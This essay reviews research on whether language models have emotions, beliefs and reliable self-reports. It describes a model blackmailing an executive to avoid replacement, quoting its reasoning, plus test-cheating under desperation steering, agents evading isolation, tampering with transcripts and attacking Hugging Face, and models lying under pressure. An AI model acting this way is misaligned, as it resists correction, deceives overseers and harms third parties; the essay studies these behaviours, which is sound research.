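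This weakens the contrast for anyone who thinks of credence as a degree of belief. But listeners can hear confidence even in nonsense words, so they can tell that a speaker is sure without knowing what the speaker is sure of. To learn that, they need the speaker to make a sincere assertion.

### Emotion without a body

A language model that produces only text has no face, pulse or tone of voice. It learned its emotional language from people and can describe a character's terror convincingly when asked for a story. Trembling hands are evidence of fear partly because trembling is hard to fake, but a model can produce "I'm terrified" as easily as any other sentence. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that in a pure conversation there is no firm line between what a model does and what it says. We can safely assume that animals have an interest in food and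 safety, but it is unclear what drives, if any, we should attribute to a model.

Most of the case for a difference between emotions and beliefs does not apply to language models. The action tendency might still apply, since a state like fear or desperation could push a model's behaviour in a typical direction. To test this, researchers need a way to detect or produce the state that doesn't rely on the model's emotional language.

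### Emotion vectors in Claude

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) developed such a method at Anthropic and applied it to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They began with 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate". For each word, they had the model write short stories about a character who felt that emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics. They told the model not to use the emotion word or any direct synonym, so it had to convey the feeling through what the character did, said and thought.

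The researchers then recorded the model's activations on each story, starting at the 50th token, by which point the emotion should be apparent. The vector for an emotion *e* was

*v*(*e*) = *m*(*e*) − *M*

where *m*(*e*) is the average activation over all the stories about *e*, and *M* is the average across all the emotions. Subtracting *M* removes whatever the stories have in common, such as being short pieces of fiction. As a further precaution, the researchers removed the main directions along which activations varied in emotionally neutral dialogues.

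To check that the vectors did not just detect emotional words, the researchers wrote prompts in which only a number changed. In one, a user says they feel great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and asks for help getting more. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 to a potentially lethal 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" vector became more active in the model's later layers, although the user sounded just as cheerful.

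The vectors also predicted what the model preferred. The researchers asked it to choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities and used the results to give each activity a chess-style rating. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, while helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to rank higher (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated "hostile" tended to rank lower (−0.74). Steering suggested that the relationship was causal. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303.

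In one example, a user asked about a contract that they had supposedly attached, but there was no attachment. The "surprised" vector became much more active as the model wrote "There's no file". If surprise reveals an earlier belief, as in the election example, this is some evidence that the model had expected to find a contract, but it is weak because the vector might respond to any text about a mismatch between expectation and fact.

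The vectors also respond to the emotions of users and fictional characters, so they are not specific to Claude's persona. They track whichever emotion is relevant to the upcoming text rather than a lasting mood. The researchers also trained a separate classifier on dialogues in which characters sometimes hid their emotions. When a character was hiding an emotion, the classifier picked the right one out of 15 in 76% of cases, against about 7% for guessing. But on ordinary documents it responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content, so the researchers doubted that they had found a lasting hidden state.

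Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that Claude has "functional emotions". They mean that Claude behaves somewhat like a person influenced by an emotion, and that internal representations of emotion concepts drive this behaviour. They do not claim that Claude feels anything.

### Steering towards blackmail and cheating

The researchers next steered the model during a blackmail test. In the test, an AI assistant called Alex learns from company emails that a new system is about to replace it, and that Kyle, the executive in charge of the change, is having an affair. The researchers used an early version of Sonnet 4.5 because the final version showed so much awareness of being tested that it never blackmailed Kyle.

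The researchers also gave the model programming tasks that it could not complete honestly. One task was to add up lists of up to 100,000 numbers about five times faster than the best available function could. The model could admit that this was impossible, or it could notice that the numbers in the test lists rose in regular steps and use a formula that gives wrong answers for many other lists. They counted the second option as cheating.

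The table gives the results for the blackmail test and for this one programming task. A steering strength of 0.05 means the added vector is 5% as long as a typical activation vector.

| Steering at strength 0.05 | Runs with blackmail | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |

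Across seven programming tasks, the rate of cheating rose from about 5% with strong steering away from desperation to about 70% with strong steering towards it.

These results support the idea that emotion representations carry an action tendency. In both settings, desperation made the model more willing to take drastic measures. It led to blackmail when the model was trying to avoid replacement and to cheating when it was trying to pass a test, so an observer who knew the model was desperate would also need to know its goal to predict its behaviour.

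Slight steering towards anger increased blackmail, but strong steering reduced it, because the model told the whole company about the affair and could no longer use it to threaten Kyle. The effect also did not depend simply on whether the emotion was positive or negative, since steering towards "happy" and towards "sad" both reduced blackmail.

### Desperation that does not show in the text

During the blackmail test, steering towards desperation made the model's written reasoning frantic. In one run it wrote, "I have to threaten Kyle. It's my only chance to survive." A reader of that transcript would easily spot the emotion.

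In the programming task, by contrast, steering the model towards desperation could lead to cheating with no clear sign of desperation in the text. In the example that Sofroniew and colleagues present, the model tried the standard function, which failed, then checked the test lists and wrote the shortcut. Steering away from calm also led to cheating, but the text then included outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." and a question about whether the model was supposed to cheat.

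An emotion representation can therefore change what a model does without changing the tone of what it writes. The cheating would not reveal the desperation either, because the model cheated in 30% of runs without steering. Someone with only the transcript would face the same difficulty as someone trying to infer a belief from a single act.

This result calls for caution because the researchers added the desperation artificially, and desperation that arises naturally during a task might be more visible in the text. In a run without steering, the "desperate" vector became more active as the model's attempts failed and less active once the shortcut had passed the tests. When activation was high, the model was complaining that the time limit was too strict. But the researchers also warn that training a model not to express negative emotions could teach it to conceal them, which would make the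 text even less informative.

### Are these states emotions?

In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, Goldenberg and Gross (2026) argue that a real emotion reorganises how a mind works, while Claude's emotion vectors only affect its output. Fear, for example, narrows attention and speeds up decisions until the danger has passed. Goldenberg and Gross do not count Claude's lack of a face or body against its having emotions. They also cite a meta-analysis of hundreds of brain-imaging studies that found no consistent pattern of brain activity for each emotion, so a single stable vector for fear looks to them more like the concept of fear than fear itself.

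They are right that the Claude study did not show a lasting change in attention or speed. Their claim that the vectors do not shift the model's motivation is less convincing. They themselves say that a shift in motivation changes how likely various actions are, and steering raised the rate of blackmail from 22% to 72%.

In *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, the philosopher Frank DeVita objects to the term "functional emotions". DeVita argues that to have them, a system would have to work in the way the correct theory of emotion describes, and there is no agreement on which theory that is. The term also encourages people to think that AI systems have the same kinds of states as living things. DeVita has the same complaint about "belief" and "desire" and proposes neutral substitutes. For example, a "B-state" links a question, the information a system has and a set of possible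 answers, each with a level of certainty.

The steering results would be the same whatever the vectors were called, so DeVita's objection does not undermine them. It is, however, a reason not to assume that a vector labelled "desperate" has the effects that desperation has in people. Only experiments can show whether it does. The objection applies to belief as much as to emotion, so it gives no reason to think that one is easier to observe than the other.

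*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) raises a more specific doubt by pointing out a tension between two findings in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a later model. When the model kept failing at a task, its "desperate" vector became more active, then subsided once the model found a way forward, even if that meant cheating. This suggests that negative emotions lead to misconduct. In other tests, however, positive emotion vectors made destructive actions more likely, and negative ones made the model stop and think.

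Peiris suggests that the vectors track situations, such as having few options left, and seem emotional only because people describe those situations in emotional language. As further evidence, Peiris cites an episode in which the model tried to prove something unprovable. Its "hopeful" and "satisfied" vectors became more active as it presented an incorrect proof. On Peiris's reading, the model had achieved nothing to be satisfied about, so it was representing a situation in which the work was finished.

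The evidence doesn't yet favour this account. People are often satisfied with wrong proofs because they believe the proofs are right. The two findings about misconduct are also compatible if different negative emotions have different effects, as fear can make people careful and desperation can make them reckless. Peiris replies that an account which allows each emotion its own effect is hard to refute, which is fair. But Peiris also argues that Sonnet 4.5 would have sounded desperate if desperation had caused its cheating. This assumes that emotions always show, which is the point in dispute.

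Peiris proposes checking the emotion vectors in episodes where Mythos Preview hid what it was doing, which could help settle the matter. The system card reports what other tools found in the model's activations during some of these episodes, but not what the emotion vectors did. If the vectors were flat while the other tools detected concealment, the emotional account would be missing something important. If Peiris is right, a high reading on the "desperate" vector would mean that the model represents itself as running out of options, which is closer to a belief about its situation than to an emotion.

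### A difference of kind or of degree?

Unless McCormick is right, many emotions differ in kind from beliefs in that they come with an aim. Fear by itself therefore makes some actions more likely, while the belief that there is a bear on the trail does so only when combined with a desire.

Emotions and beliefs vary in how clearly they show in behaviour. Some emotions, such as regret, have hardly any outward sign, while confidence can often be heard in the voice. A belief can show in a pattern of behaviour even if no single act reveals it. Smolin and Wilder (2026) found in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* that, for highly capable models, an inferred belief helps to predict the model's outputs.

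The difference between emotions and beliefs is smaller in language models than in people. Models have no faces or voices to reveal an emotion, and the programming task shows that desperation can change a model's behaviour while its writing stays calm. Sofroniew and colleagues knew that desperation was affecting the model in that run only because they had induced it.

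## How well can a model's choices reveal its beliefs?

If someone keeps investing in a fund that tracks the American stock market, we can infer that they expect the market to rise, even if they never say so. The philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann argue that we have much less evidence of this kind about a language model, because it only produces text. They also point out that a model can base its answer on anything the prompt includes or omits. A tester who rewords a question may therefore also change the model's evidence.

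Economists have a similar worry about people. In experiments by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people chose differently between the same options when the wording changed. Some economists reply that the participants may reasonably have taken the wording as a hint about the options.

The argument is weaker for agents that use tools. They too produce only text, but software runs some of it as commands, which can delete files, send emails or break into a server. An observer can compare what an agent tells its user with what it does, as we can compare an investor's forecasts with their investments. However, the agent's behaviour still depends just as much on the prompt. An agent that deletes a file may believe the file is real or part of a test, and the deletion means something different in each case.

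Testers can also put the same case to a model many times, changing only the question, and unlike a person, the model won't remember its earlier answers. If the answers are still consistent, text may be better evidence of belief than it seems.

### Sixteen questions about one case

Smolin and Wilder tested this on nine models, with 500 cases in each of three domains. For kidney disease, a model read the profile of a real patient from a US health survey and judged whether the patient had the disease. For Werewolf, a game in which most players try to identify the hidden werewolves, it read the transcript of an unfinished game and judged whether a particular player was a werewolf. For social science, it read the materials of a survey experiment and judged whether the average response would be higher in one condition than the other.

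The researchers asked 16 questions about every case. Three were about how likely the event was, and the model answered with a number between 0 and 1, a point on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", or one of five ranges. One question called for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. In the other 12, the researchers also asked for a decision but told the model what would make the action worthwhile. They did this in three ways, which the table shows for kidney disease.

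| Screen if the probability of disease is at least | Bet on the patient having the disease | Cost of missing a sick patient, compared with screening a healthy one |
|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | Win 2 points or lose 1 | 2 times |
| 20% | Win 4 points or lose 1 | 4 times |
| 10% | Win 9 points or lose 1 | 9 times |
| 5% | Win 19 points or lose 1 | 19 times |

Each row describes the same choice for anyone who wants the best average result. A bet that wins *r* points with probability *z* and otherwise loses 1 point is worth taking when *z* × *r* > 1 − *z*, or *z* > 1/(*r* + 1). If *r* is 4, that threshold is 20%.

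If a model has a credence that the patient is ill, that one number should lie behind all 16 answers. Smolin and Wilder therefore assumed that there is a hidden number *z* between 0 and 1 for each case, and they estimated it from the model's answers. For each yes-or-no decision, they used the formula

logit Pr(*a* = 1 | *z*) = *α* + *β* · logit(*z*)

where *a* = 1 means that the model takes the action, and logit(*p*) is the natural logarithm of the odds, *p*/(1 − *p*). In words, the higher the credence, the more likely the action. The numbers *α* and *β* are fitted constants for each question. Together they determine the credence at which the model is equally likely to act or not, and *β* determines how sharply it switches from one to the other.

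Suppose that *α* is 2.77 and *β* is 2 for one of the screening questions. The model is then equally likely to recommend screening or not when *z* is 0.2. It recommends screening about 16% of the time when *z* is 0.1, and about 88% of the time when *z* is 0.4. If *α* were 8.32 and *β* were 6, the model would still be equally likely to recommend screening or not when *z* is 0.2, but it would recommend screening less than 1% of the time when *z* is 0.1 and more than 99% of the time when *z* is 0.4.

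The researchers assumed that when they asked the model for a numerical probability, its answer would equal *z* on average, with some random variation. This assumption puts *z* on the same scale as a probability.

### Why the hidden number needs restrictions

Without restrictions, a single number could encode any behaviour. Suppose a model answered yes, no, yes, yes to four of the decisions about a patient. An observer could record these answers as 0.1011 and "predict" each decision by reading the corresponding digit. The number would have nothing to do with how likely the patient was to be ill.

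Smolin and Wilder rule this out by requiring *β* to be positive, so that a higher *z* always makes the action more likely. The digit code breaks this rule, because raising the number from 0.1011 to 0.1100 changes the third answer from yes to no. They also assume that, once *z* is known, one answer gives no further information about another. Any dependence between the answers must therefore come from *z*.

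In a separate essay, Wilder gives a more general reason for such restrictions. Any behaviour fits some combination of beliefs and desires if we allow bizarre ones, as Bennett's example of the monkey and the eagle showed. An observer therefore needs a standard for how a rational agent's beliefs and actions should fit together. Predictability alone doesn't show that a system has beliefs, since a system without them can be perfectly predictable.

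Relaxing the restrictions did not improve the researchers' predictions, whether they allowed two hidden numbers for each case or replaced the straight line in the formula with a more flexible curve.

### Results for strong and weak models

The researchers fitted the formulas on most of the cases and tested them on the rest. For each test case, they estimated *z* from the three likelihood questions and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also used the decisions to predict the answers about likelihood.

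One measure of success was concordance, which is how often the predictions correctly ordered two cases in which a model gave different answers. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions explained 60–90% of the variation in their answers (*R*²). Scores broadly followed general ability, with weaker models scoring much lower. The strongest models came close to switching at a fixed value of *z*, while the weakest became only slightly more likely to act as *z* rose.

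A harder test was to predict answers to a kind of question that had played no part in the fitting. The researchers used the formula

logit Pr(*a* = 1 | *z*) = *α* + *β* · [logit(*z*) − logit(*τ*)]

where *τ* is the threshold that the instructions imply, such as 20% for a bet that wins 4 points or loses 1. This time *α* and *β* were the same for all the questions. The researchers could then fit the formula on thresholds and bets and test it on error costs, or fit it on two domains and test it on the third. For the most capable models, the predictions remained accurate even when both the domain and the type of question were new, with *R*² between roughly 0.6 and 0.8. For weaker models, accuracy fell considerably. This is some of the best evidence in the study, because someone who had merely memorised how a model answers questions about kidney patients would have no basis for predicting its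 bets on Werewolf.

The study also bears on whether we can simply ask a model for its credence. For the best models, the stated probability alone predicted the other answers nearly as well as all the remaining answers did together, achieving more than 90% of their improvement over guessing. For example, if the remaining answers together gave a concordance of 0.90, where guessing gives 0.50, the stated probability alone would give more than 0.86. For weak models, the stated probability was a much poorer guide.

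The framing of a decision also affected weaker models. They often needed a higher *z* to accept a bet than to take the equivalent action under a stated threshold. A model might put an event at 60% and still refuse a bet on it that paid 2 to 1. Smolin and Wilder argue that such a model could still have a degree of belief that affects all its answers, but that it doesn't use as a probability. Refusing the bet could also be ordinary caution about gambling. The argument is reasonable for the models in the middle of the range but generous to the weakest ones, because no value of *z* predicts their decisions well.

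Each task involved a single decision about something with two possible answers, so the results don't show whether one belief would guide a long series of actions. The researchers also excluded any case in which a model didn't give readable answers to all 16 questions, which removed 37% of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B. Because they told the models to write out their reasoning before answering, a strong model could estimate a probability in writing and then apply the rule it had been given. That is a sensible way to use a belief, but the models might be less consistent if they had to answer immediately.

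### Different reasoning, different credences

One objection is that all 16 answers draw on the same patient profile. If a model answers yes to almost any question about elderly patients with high blood pressure, a number for how ill the patient looks would predict its answers, and that number need not be a credence.

Smolin and Wilder ran an experiment that helps to answer this, though they designed it to test whether beliefs belong to a model as a whole or to each separate run of it. They had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about 30 cases from each domain, five times per case, without giving a number. They then started five separate continuations from the end of each piece of reasoning and asked for a probability in each.

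About half of the variation in the answers to a given case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning that the continuations started from, which would not happen if *z* depended only on the profile. When the researchers repeated the experiment with all 16 questions, they predicted a model's answers better from other answers that followed the same reasoning than from answers that followed different reasoning about the same case.

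So the reasoning changed something that affected many different answers. For an interpretationist, *z* has most of what makes something a credence, because it responds to evidence, changes as the model thinks and helps to predict a range of decisions. This holds even if, as a sceptic could still say, *z* only summarises the text so far, including the reasoning.

The beliefs seem to belong partly to the model and partly to each run. Answers that followed different reasoning still predicted one another fairly well, so separate runs of a model seem to share much of their view of a case. But each run can also reach its own view, which fits Chalmers's suggestion that the believer is something like the conversation.

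### What instructed payoffs can and cannot do

Here the experimenters set the stakes, whereas the observer in the umbrella example did not know what was at stake for each person. Suppose a model recommends screening when it is told that missing a sick patient is 19 or 9 times as bad as screening a healthy one, but not when it is told 4 times or twice as bad. If the model has accepted those ratios, its credence that the patient is sick is between 10% and 20%.

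It is unclear whether models respond to incentives. In Jessica Hullman's satirical dialogue *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, a speaker tries to present research on how language models make decisions, and the audience objects to nearly every word, starting with "beliefs". When someone suggests putting a scoring rule in the prompt, the speaker admits that models might not react to it, because they don't experience rewards as people do.

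Comparing the types of question partly answers this. Suppose a model privately treated a missed illness as twice as bad as the instructions said. If told that a missed illness was 4 times as bad as a needless screening, the model would act as if it were 8 times as bad and recommend screening whenever its credence in disease was above 1/9, or about 11%. But if told to screen patients with at least a 20% chance of disease, it would still switch at 20%. The mismatch would reveal the private preference. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model for which Smolin and Wilder show these switching points, switched close to the instructed values for all three types of question. The method can work even if a model doesn't care about points, as long as the model can work out what someone who did care would choose.

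However, a model that can do this can also work out what someone with a different credence would choose. In the Werewolf cases, the model always had the position of a player who was not a werewolf. If it were a werewolf instead, it might know that a player called Jamie was its partner and have to answer where the villagers could read its answers. It could then answer all 16 questions like a villager who thought there was a 10% chance that Jamie was a werewolf. The answers would be fully consistent with each other, and the researchers would estimate *z* at 0.1, although the model's real credence was 1.

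Consistent answers therefore show which credence a model is acting on during a test, but a model with a reason to mislead may act on a different one elsewhere. The most capable models give the most consistent answers and are probably also the best at keeping up a pretence. Bennett's advice still applies. To find the real belief, a tester needs a situation in which the pretence and the real belief lead to different behaviour. This may be hard to arrange if the model suspects a test.

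### Confidence and the decision to abstain

So far, *z* has been a number that researchers estimate from a model's answers. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, looked for a similar quantity inside models and tested whether it affects their choices. They gave four models 1,000 factual questions with four possible answers each, such as who received a certain engineering award in 2010. Most of the models replied with a single digit and no written reasoning.

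At first, the models had to choose one of the four answers. The researchers measured a model's confidence by the probability it gave to its chosen answer. They rescaled these probabilities so that, for example, answers given with 70% confidence would be right about 70% of the time. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain.

In the first round, GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, had to answer every question and got 63.7% right. When it could abstain, it did so on 56.6% of the questions and got 69.1% of the rest right. Its first-round confidence predicted which questions it would later avoid, with an effect about ten times as large as that of question difficulty. At a confidence of about 77%, it was equally likely to answer or abstain.

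To test for a causal effect, the researchers steered Gemma 3 27B, a model whose activations they could change. They built a vector from the difference between its average activations on high-confidence and low-confidence questions. Without steering, the model abstained 28.2% of the time. Strong steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and strong steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%.

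The steering result is less decisive than it looks. For the high-confidence questions, the researchers picked those on which the model most strongly preferred an answer to abstaining. The vector may therefore partly represent reluctance to abstain, and adding it could reduce abstention regardless of the model's confidence. The link between first-round confidence and later abstention doesn't have this problem, because the model couldn't abstain when the researchers measured that confidence.

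Kumaran and colleagues also told the models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a given threshold. GPT-4o abstained more often as the threshold rose, but it was much too cautious. When its confidence was 80%, it abstained about half the time if told to use a threshold of 46%. An observer who assumed it was following the instruction exactly would have put its confidence at 46%. Gemma 3 27B hardly responded to the original instruction, so the researchers tried 20 rewordings and used the one that worked best.

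The researchers separately showed each model its own answer and had it rate how likely the answer was to be correct. These ratings were worse than the measured probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. But they helped predict when a model would abstain, even after the researchers accounted for the measured probabilities, so neither measure captured everything that guided the choice. This is in some tension with Smolin and Wilder's finding that one number was enough, although the two studies used different tasks and mostly different models.

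### The break-in at Hugging Face

Outside experiments, nobody sets the payoffs, so an observer has to infer beliefs and desires together. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking exercises. In each exercise, an agent had to break into a program through one particular flaw and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proved it had succeeded. Many of the exercises were impossible because the flaw could not be used in that way. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of these then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

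In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) tried to find out why. Two of them work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and the third at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged.

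Within hours of starting to exchange messages, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any exercise. A desire to steal the answers therefore doesn't explain why hundreds of them kept working for days on ways to deceive the scoring system. Wijk and colleagues attribute this to a false belief the agents formed after reading the research paper on ExploitGym. The agents thought the scorer would check their transcripts and fail anyone who had not obtained the flag through the intended flaw. OpenAI was not running any such check, so they could have passed by submitting the flags they had calculated.

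False beliefs are especially useful to an observer, because an agent that holds one should act differently from an agent that knows the facts. An agent that wanted to pass and knew how the scoring worked would have submitted its flag and stopped, whereas one that expected its transcript to be checked would try to hide how it had got the flag. At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and some found ways to make it look as if they had run a different command. Agents also warned newcomers not to look at the calculated flags, which they thought would count against anyone whose transcript contained them.

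The same belief helps explain the attack, since the agents hoped to find information about the scorer on Hugging Face. The investigators had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labelled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts. It judged that about 60 mainly wanted to understand or reach the scorer, and about 30 mainly wanted to find solutions or transcripts. The investigators did not have time to check these labels closely. They also warn that the model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made mistakes in its analysis and had taken part in the attack, since about 5% of the agents ran on it.

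Individual agents' actions sometimes closely matched their stated credences. One agent prepared a script to interfere with the scoring program but later deleted it. Shortly before submitting its work, the agent had written that it was more than 90% sure its calculated flag was right, and that the script had perhaps a 20% chance of making it fail.

Another agent, which coordinated much of the group's work, hoped that Hugging Face's network would connect to the computers running the exercises. It sent other agents to look for a connection. After they found none, it seemed to lose interest in the attack, which makes sense if it cared about the exercises and not about Hugging Face. But its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of time.

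Much of this evidence comes from the agents' written reasoning, which may not give the real reasons for what they did. But the philosopher Raphaël Millière points out that researchers can test such claims about what agents believe and want without access to a model's internals, because the claims imply what the agents would have done in other circumstances. If the claims are correct, agents who learned for certain that nobody would check their transcripts should have submitted the calculated flags and left Hugging Face alone. Learning this should have made little difference if they had wanted Hugging Face's private data for its own sake.

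Researchers could rerun the exercises on an isolated network and give only some of the agents this information. They could not easily use the original agents, because about 95% of them ran on an experimental model that OpenAI has since deactivated and closed to its own researchers.

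## Can a model's reports about itself be trusted?

Suppose the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still available, and an investigator wanted to know whether one of them expected anyone to check its transcript. The investigator could ask "Will anyone check your transcript?" or "Do you believe that anyone will check your transcript?" The questions sound alike, but the first is about OpenAI's scoring system and the second is about the agent, so the answers can be wrong in different ways.

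### Asking about the world and asking about the speaker

The philosopher Gareth Evans observed in 1982 that people usually answer questions about their beliefs by thinking about the world. Someone asked whether they think there will be a third world war thinks about armies and alliances, just as they would if asked whether there will be such a war, rather than searching their mind for a belief. If they conclude that there will be one, they say "Yes, I think so."

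A language model could do the same. If it can work out that Paris is the capital of France, it can truthfully report that it believes this, even if it cannot examine its own activations.

Evans's method doesn't work for every question about belief. People can't use it to find out what they believed ten minutes ago, before they learned something new, or why they believe what they do. It also fails when someone sincerely says that a bridge is safe but always takes a longer route to avoid it. They can't find out whether some part of them believes the bridge is dangerous by thinking harder about the bridge. For that they need either introspection or the kind of evidence an onlooker would use.

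An insincere speaker can lie about any subject, but questions about the speaker raise a further problem, because the speaker may lack access to the answer. Current models lack access to some surprisingly basic facts about themselves. *LLMs don't know who they are* (Variengien, 2026) asked recent Claude and OpenAI models which model they were, without the background instructions that normally tell them. They knew which family they belonged to but not their version or tier. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, and Haiku 5.5, one of its weaker ones, rated their own abilities about equally. They barely changed these estimates even when they could search the web and write code to test themselves. These were quick experiments, but they suggest that a model's picture of itself may come more from texts about earlier models than from its own performance.

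Training can also shape what a model says about itself. A model that has learned to say that AI systems have no beliefs will deny believing that Paris is the capital of France, then name the capital correctly when asked. Even an accurate self-description may come from training. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, gives the example of a model that correctly calls itself a transformer, the standard design for language models, because it learned to say so, without inspecting its own architecture.

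Questions about the world avoid some of these problems, but models tend to favour answers suggested in the prompt. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues gave open models multiple-choice exam questions with a hint that a professor, a friend or a dog thought a certain answer was right. On average, a hint raised the log-odds of the suggested answer by a roughly constant amount. If that amount were 1, an answer with a probability of 10% would rise to 23%, and one with a probability of 50% would rise to 73%. The effect persisted when the prompt described the source as inaccurate or warned the model not to trust it. One small model's reasoning included the sentence "I must trust the Dog's intuition." Asking a model "Is it true that this is a test?" may likewise hint at an answer.

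### Lying under pressure

If someone says one thing when they have a reason to mislead and another when they have none, the second answer is probably closer to what they believe. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to measure how often models lie. Each of its 1,500 examples is built around a proposition whose truth is known, such as that the US poverty rate in 2020 was 11.4%. The model answers a "pressure prompt", which gives it a reason to misstate the fact, and neutral questions about the same fact.

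Suppose researchers put pressure on a model by asking it to write a press release for an official who wants poverty to look rare. If the model gives a poverty rate of 4% in the release but 11.4% when asked neutrally, the researchers count a lie. If it gives 15% both times, they count the answer as wrong but honest. This method measures honesty separately from accuracy, whereas many earlier tests confused the two.

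The researchers ask the neutral question three times. For yes-or-no propositions, they also ask two indirect questions about related details. If the answers conflict, they record that the model has no belief on the subject and so cannot have lied about it. They don't count an evasive answer to the pressure prompt as a lie either. Another language model identifies the position expressed in each answer, and a program compares the results. The researchers labelled 150 examples by hand and agreed with the automated verdict in 86.4% of them.

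The models tested, from early 2025 and before, lied often. Among the ten with exact figures listed, the share of lies ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but tended to be less honest (−0.60).

All this depends on treating the neutral answers as the model's beliefs. Ren and colleagues define a belief as the answer a model gives when it is under no pressure to deceive, as long as that answer is consistent with its answers to related questions. The consistency checks exclude guesses, but not a falsehood that the model tells everyone. If a model had learned to deny some event to everyone, it would give the same denial with or without pressure, and would be counted as honest.

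The method also assumes that the pressure changes what the model says but not what it believes. The researchers therefore left out prompts that mention new evidence, since a model might reasonably change its mind. That may not be enough, because Guo and colleagues found that a suggestion alone can shift a model's answer. If a pressure prompt persuaded a model, the researchers would count a sincere mistake as a lie.

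The researchers also didn't check whether the model intended to deceive anyone. They relied on realistic scenarios in which its words could plausibly mislead a reader. When a model writes as a press officer, whether the model itself has lied depends partly on whether the beliefs belong to the model or the character.

As a check, the researchers asked GPT-4o about its earlier answers in a way meant to take it out of the role it had been playing. Excluding evasive cases, GPT-4o agreed with the researchers 83.6% of the time about whether it had lied. This supports their labels but isn't strong evidence of introspection, because GPT-4o could see its earlier answers and compare them with what it would say now, as any well-informed reader could.

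### Planting a thought

Testing whether a report depends on an internal state is easier when the state is known. Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, therefore put a known state into the model, using a form of steering called concept injection. For example, to get a vector for "bread", Lindsey recorded the model's activations just before it replied to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. Lindsey then told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into its activations, added the vector while it was answering, and asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what it was about.

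Lindsey holds that a report shows introspective awareness only if it meets four conditions. It must be accurate, and it must depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report. The state must also influence the report internally, so it doesn't count if a model learns from rereading its own words that it keeps mentioning bread. Finally, the model must register the state before putting it into words. If we asked a model what it was thinking about while steering it towards "love", it might begin "I am thinking about" and then say "love" merely because the steering made that word likely. A model is less able to pass this way if we ask whether it has *detected* anything, because making "love" more likely doesn't by itself produce a "yes".

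Lindsey therefore counted a success only if the model said it detected a thought, correctly named the concept before using the word in any other way, and wrote coherently. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials with the best settings, which meant injecting the vector about two-thirds of the way through the model's layers. It often missed weak injections, and strong ones could take over its answer. Sometimes the concept affected the answer without the model reporting it, as in "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

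One success in five would mean little if the model often claimed to detect thoughts that weren't there, or if any disturbance made it say yes. The table shows how Lindsey tested explanations like these.

| Rival explanation | Control | Result for Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| The model claims to detect thoughts regardless | Inject nothing | No false alarms in 100 trials |
| Injection makes it say yes to any question | Inject during unrelated questions that it normally answers no | No more yes answers than usual |
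| Any disturbance has the same effect | Inject random vectors | Detection in 9 of 100 trials, at four times the usual strength |
| It says yes so that it can mention the concept | Invite it to discuss a concept of its choice if it detects nothing | Detection in 18% of 50 trials |

These are good controls, but the one with unrelated questions has a weakness. An injection might make a model slightly more likely to answer yes to any question. That might not change its answer to a question where it would almost certainly say no, but it could change its answer to an odd question about its own thoughts. Ruling this out would require unrelated questions on which the model was equally close to saying yes.

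The results also depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", without explaining the experiment, Opus 4.1 said yes in 20% of cases with no injection and 42% with one. But its answer suggested awareness of the injected concept in only 2 of 50 trials.

Training also affects the results. Some older Claude models were reluctant to take part. Versions that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals did better, but some of them also raised many false alarms. No model trained only to predict text, the first stage of training, reported injected concepts more often than it raised false alarms. So a learned habit of denying inner states may lower a model's score, and a willingness to claim them may raise it.

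### Did you mean to say that?

Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to the questions an investigator would want to ask. Lindsey showed Claude a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and then filled in an unrelated answer, such as "bread", on Claude's behalf. When Lindsey asked whether it had meant to say that, Claude usually apologised and called it an accident. But if Lindsey had injected the vector for "bread" while Claude was reading the original sentence, Claude more often said it had meant the answer, and sometimes invented a reason for it. Injecting the vector for a different word, or injecting the one for "bread" only after the answer, didn't have the same effect.

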